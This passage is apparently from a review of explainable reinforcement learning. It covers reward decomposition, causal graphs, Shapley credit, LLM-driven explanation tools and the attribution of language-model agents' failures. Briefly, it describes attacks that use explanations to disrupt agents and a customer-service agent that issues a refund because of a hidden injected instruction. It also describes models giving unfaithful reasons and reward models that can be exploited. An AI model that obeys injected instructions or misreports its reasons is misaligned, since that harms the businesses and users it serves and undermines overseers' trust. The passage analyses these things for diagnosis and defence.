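- With only records of past behaviour, fit a surrogate, such as a decision tree or a causal graph.

Milani and colleagues warn that a copy learned from recorded behaviour may fail in new situations, because it was trained only on the recorded states. When an explanation must hold there too, building a new agent with a readable policy may be better than relying on the copy.

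For a robot with camera input, the first choice is a policy that detects objects and chooses actions based on named relations between them, as SCoBots do. Such a policy can show that people within reach of the robot's path affect its decisions, which a heat map over pixels cannot. An attention map is a poor substitute. The weights in Zambaldi's maps link parts of the image only to each other, although Heuillet and colleagues describe them as associated with the agent's available actions. If the detector is unreliable or nobody can name what matters, such as a particular shine on a wet floor, it is better to keep the neural policy, decompose its reward, and test suspected causes by changing the scene.

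A graph of strategic quantities, such as the number of barracks, suits a team of many units better than one that ties each arrow to an action. This recommendation relies on the argument about simultaneous moves rather than a measured advantage. Zhang and colleagues did not test their graphs against action influence models, because the two methods explain different things. Their standard rule for drawing arrows can miss an effect that occurs only in some situations. For such cases, they suggest grouping similar situations and drawing an arrow if the effect is consistent within any group.

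A graph of the whole team doesn't show how much credit each member deserves. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which members could join. Suppose robots A and B together earn a reward of 10, while A alone would earn 4 and B alone would earn nothing. A adds 4 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 7. B adds 0 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its share is 3. Heuillet and colleagues describe a method that divides a team's reward this way during training, and consider Shapley values a promising basis for more general explanation methods. A member's current subtask explains what it is doing at a given moment better than the graph or Shapley values do.

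### Letting a language model choose the method

Users ask several kinds of question in a row. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) argues that a system should combine several levels of explanation in one conversation: what the agent perceived, which goal it was pursuing, how it expected others to behave, and what it thought they expected of it. The five families mostly cover the first two levels. The delivery robot has no model of people's expectations, so any explanation it gave at the last level would be made up.

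*TalkToAgent* offers several explanation methods through a chat window. Its five language-model agents all use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default. A coordinator reads the user's question and picks a tool. A coder writes any program the tool needs, an evaluator checks the result, a debugger suggests corrections, and an explainer describes the resulting charts. The tools cover three types of question: which inputs influenced an action, what the reinforcement learning agent expects to gain, and what would have happened otherwise.

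For questions about expected gains, the coder rewrites the reward function's code to return a list of named parts instead of one number. The system then simulates the trained agent and charts each part over time. This makes reward decomposition possible without retraining. The researchers report no accuracy figure for the rewriting. A program could check that the parts always add up to the original reward, but this check would miss a split that put half the energy penalty under "delivery".

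The simulation follows the most probable path, as in the method of van der Waa and colleagues, so it would also leave out the delivery robot's collision risk. Averaging many simulated trips would solve this problem but require more computation per question.

The system also handles alternatives that users describe loosely. If a user asks about more cautious behaviour, the coordinator chooses a smoothing factor α, and the new actions follow

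new action = previous new action + α (original action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, each action moves 30% of the way towards what the agent would have done. For an entirely different strategy, such as switching a pump fully on or off, the coder writes a new policy. The system runs the alternative for a chosen period, then returns control to the original agent.

The test case was a simulated plant with four connected water tanks, where the agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. The researchers wrote 90 questions and repeated the test ten times. The table shows how often the coordinator chose the right type of tool.

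| Model | With example questions | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

The best setting made about two mistakes in 90 questions. Most mistakes were on questions about loosely described behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which other tools could also have handled, so some were harmless. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details, such as times and voltages, correctly every time. But the researchers wrote all 90 questions to fit the available tools, and real users will also ask questions that fit none of the tools.

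Writing new policies was harder. The researchers tried ten requests in seven rounds and allowed up to ten attempts at each. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same error, usually a list of numbers of the wrong shape. The debugger reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures. Some programs ran but did the wrong thing. One was supposed to set a pump to its maximum whenever a tank was low but did not always do so, an error the evaluator detected.

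The final explanations have the weakest support, because the researchers judged them themselves and ran no user study. In one example, a user asks whether doing the opposite would prevent the first tank's level from briefly moving the wrong way. According to the paper's main text, the opposite action relieved this problem at once but made it worse in the second tank. However, the explainer's printed answer is that it amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. After preparing one of their figures, the researchers also corrected an error in the tool that ranks inputs. The explainer had also turned the uncorrected numbers into fluent sentences, so fluent wording does not show that the underlying numbers are right.

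One safeguard is to use the language model only to translate the question into a database query, as in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026). A separate program summarises the matching records of the agent's behaviour, so the model can still mistranslate the question but cannot add anything to the answer. *TalkToAgent* is more flexible, and is the better choice when the user needs simulated alternatives and an engineer can inspect the charts.

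*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) found that users of a planning program rated a language-model interface for explanations significantly higher than a standard one. They also reached an acceptable plan in fewer rounds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Outside games and simulators

The tanks are closer to industry than an Atari game, but still simulated. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that methods that look for an alternative state, in which the agent would act differently, have so far been applied only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Other methods have been tried in somewhat more realistic conditions. CrystalBox used recorded network conditions, and Cruz and colleagues tried their success probabilities on a real robot with one user. Milani and colleagues also cite a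 2021 study by Bica and colleagues that used real healthcare data, but it explained experts' decisions by the outcomes they seemed to prefer, so it did not test explanations of a trained agent at work.

These examples show that some of the calculations work on real data, but not that an operator made better decisions over months of use. Heuillet and colleagues observed in 2020 that most methods were designed for one task and could not easily be extended to others. This is still a problem because people must supply inputs specific to each task. A hospital, for example, could not reuse the tank controller's reward parts or a strategy game's causal variables.

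Once an agent is deployed, explanations can also help attackers. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks that use explanations to find the moments when an agent's action matters most. Interfering with 10% of time steps could substantially reduce an agent's reward, and more faithful explanations made the attacks more effective. Anyone who learns that the delivery robot avoids the hall when three people are in it can divert it by gathering three people there. An operator may need to know that threshold, but a public display should probably leave it out.

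### Language-model agents

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that search the web, write programs and operate other software. Few applications of the five families to these agents have appeared. One obstacle for reward decomposition is that the usual training methods provide no Q-values to split. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that most of them score a complete run and give the same signal to every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts a task several times, and *OPPO* (2026) gives the signal for attempt i as

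A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

R_i is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two of four attempts succeed and earn 1, every token in those two gets about +1 and every token in the others about −1. A useless web search in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that found the answer.

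If the reward is a sum, a program can still split the signal for a whole attempt by reward term. Suppose one attempt earns 1 for being correct but badly formatted, and another earns 0.5 for being wrong but well formatted. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the first attempt's signal of +1 consists of +2 for correctness and −1 for format. This split explains why training favoured the attempt, but not why the agent took any particular step. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) gives a limit on how much performance can suffer if training handles such parts separately. The limit depends on how strongly the parts vary together. Both this result and Terzolo and Sinha's split by subtask concern training.

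Some language models may have Q-values that an explanation could use. A few training methods learn Q-values, and the 2025 survey cites a study by Demircan and colleagues that found signs of a process like Q-learning inside a language model. Nobody has yet turned these values into a chart that compares an agent's options.

Causal and consequence-based ideas have gone further, because a developer can rerun a language-model agent from any step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) considers a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision. To find the decisive step, the method reruns the agent many times from a given step to the end, keeping everything before that step fixed and having the same model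 choose the step again. It then compares how often the runs end badly.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant first step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still significantly changes the result. When a failure requires two steps to go wrong together, the method uses Shapley values to divide the effect between them. In one artificial test, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3. These effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, which is more than the total effect of 0.91. The exact Shapley values are 0.455 each, and the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

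This is good evidence that the calculation works when the answer is known. The demonstrations used imitation tools because explaining one refund with real tools could mean issuing many more. The method applies to any language-model agent, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning. It shows where a run went wrong, but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version instead of letting the agent choose again. A second language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and a step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. Across four benchmarks, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. On three of the benchmarks, however, a model predicted the outcome of the corrected run instead of rerunning it. The test also labels steps as responsible too easily,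 because supplying a correct final answer can make a run succeed even if the real mistake came much earlier.

The method requires the agent to record its work as separate, labelled steps. On school mathematics problems, this lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%. A developer who wants to locate errors may still find the method worthwhile, but someone who only wants correct answers has little reason to use it.

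Other methods look for the parts of an agent's history that led to an action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) removes one sentence at a time and measures how much the probability of the action changes. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) also takes the auditor's question into account, for much the same reason that explanations of the delivery robot need a foil. If an agent cancels a booking, one auditor may ask why it did so and another where it got the booking number, and the answers lie in different parts of the history.

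Asking the agent for its reasons would be easier, but its answers may not be faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a model's stated reasons with the correct type of reason for each case. They matched in 37.8% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 47.4% after training that rewarded faithfulness. A match doesn't prove that the model used the reason, so *Why2Speak* also looked for the reason in the model's internal activity before the model had written anything. Activity after that point might only reflect the text the model had just produced.

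Debugging the reward is harder too, because the reward for a language model often comes from another neural network trained on people's preferences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such a network so that its score combines features that people can interpret, which comes close to a reward with named parts. But *reward-lens* (2026) found, in two reward models in practical use, that the size of a component's contribution to the score did not predict the effect of intervening on that component. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead rewrites an answer, has the reward model score it again, and uses the change in score to train a program that explains the scores. He, Wu and colleagues then used its explanations to find likely biases and retrain the reward model, which made it harder to exploit on tests designed for that purpose.
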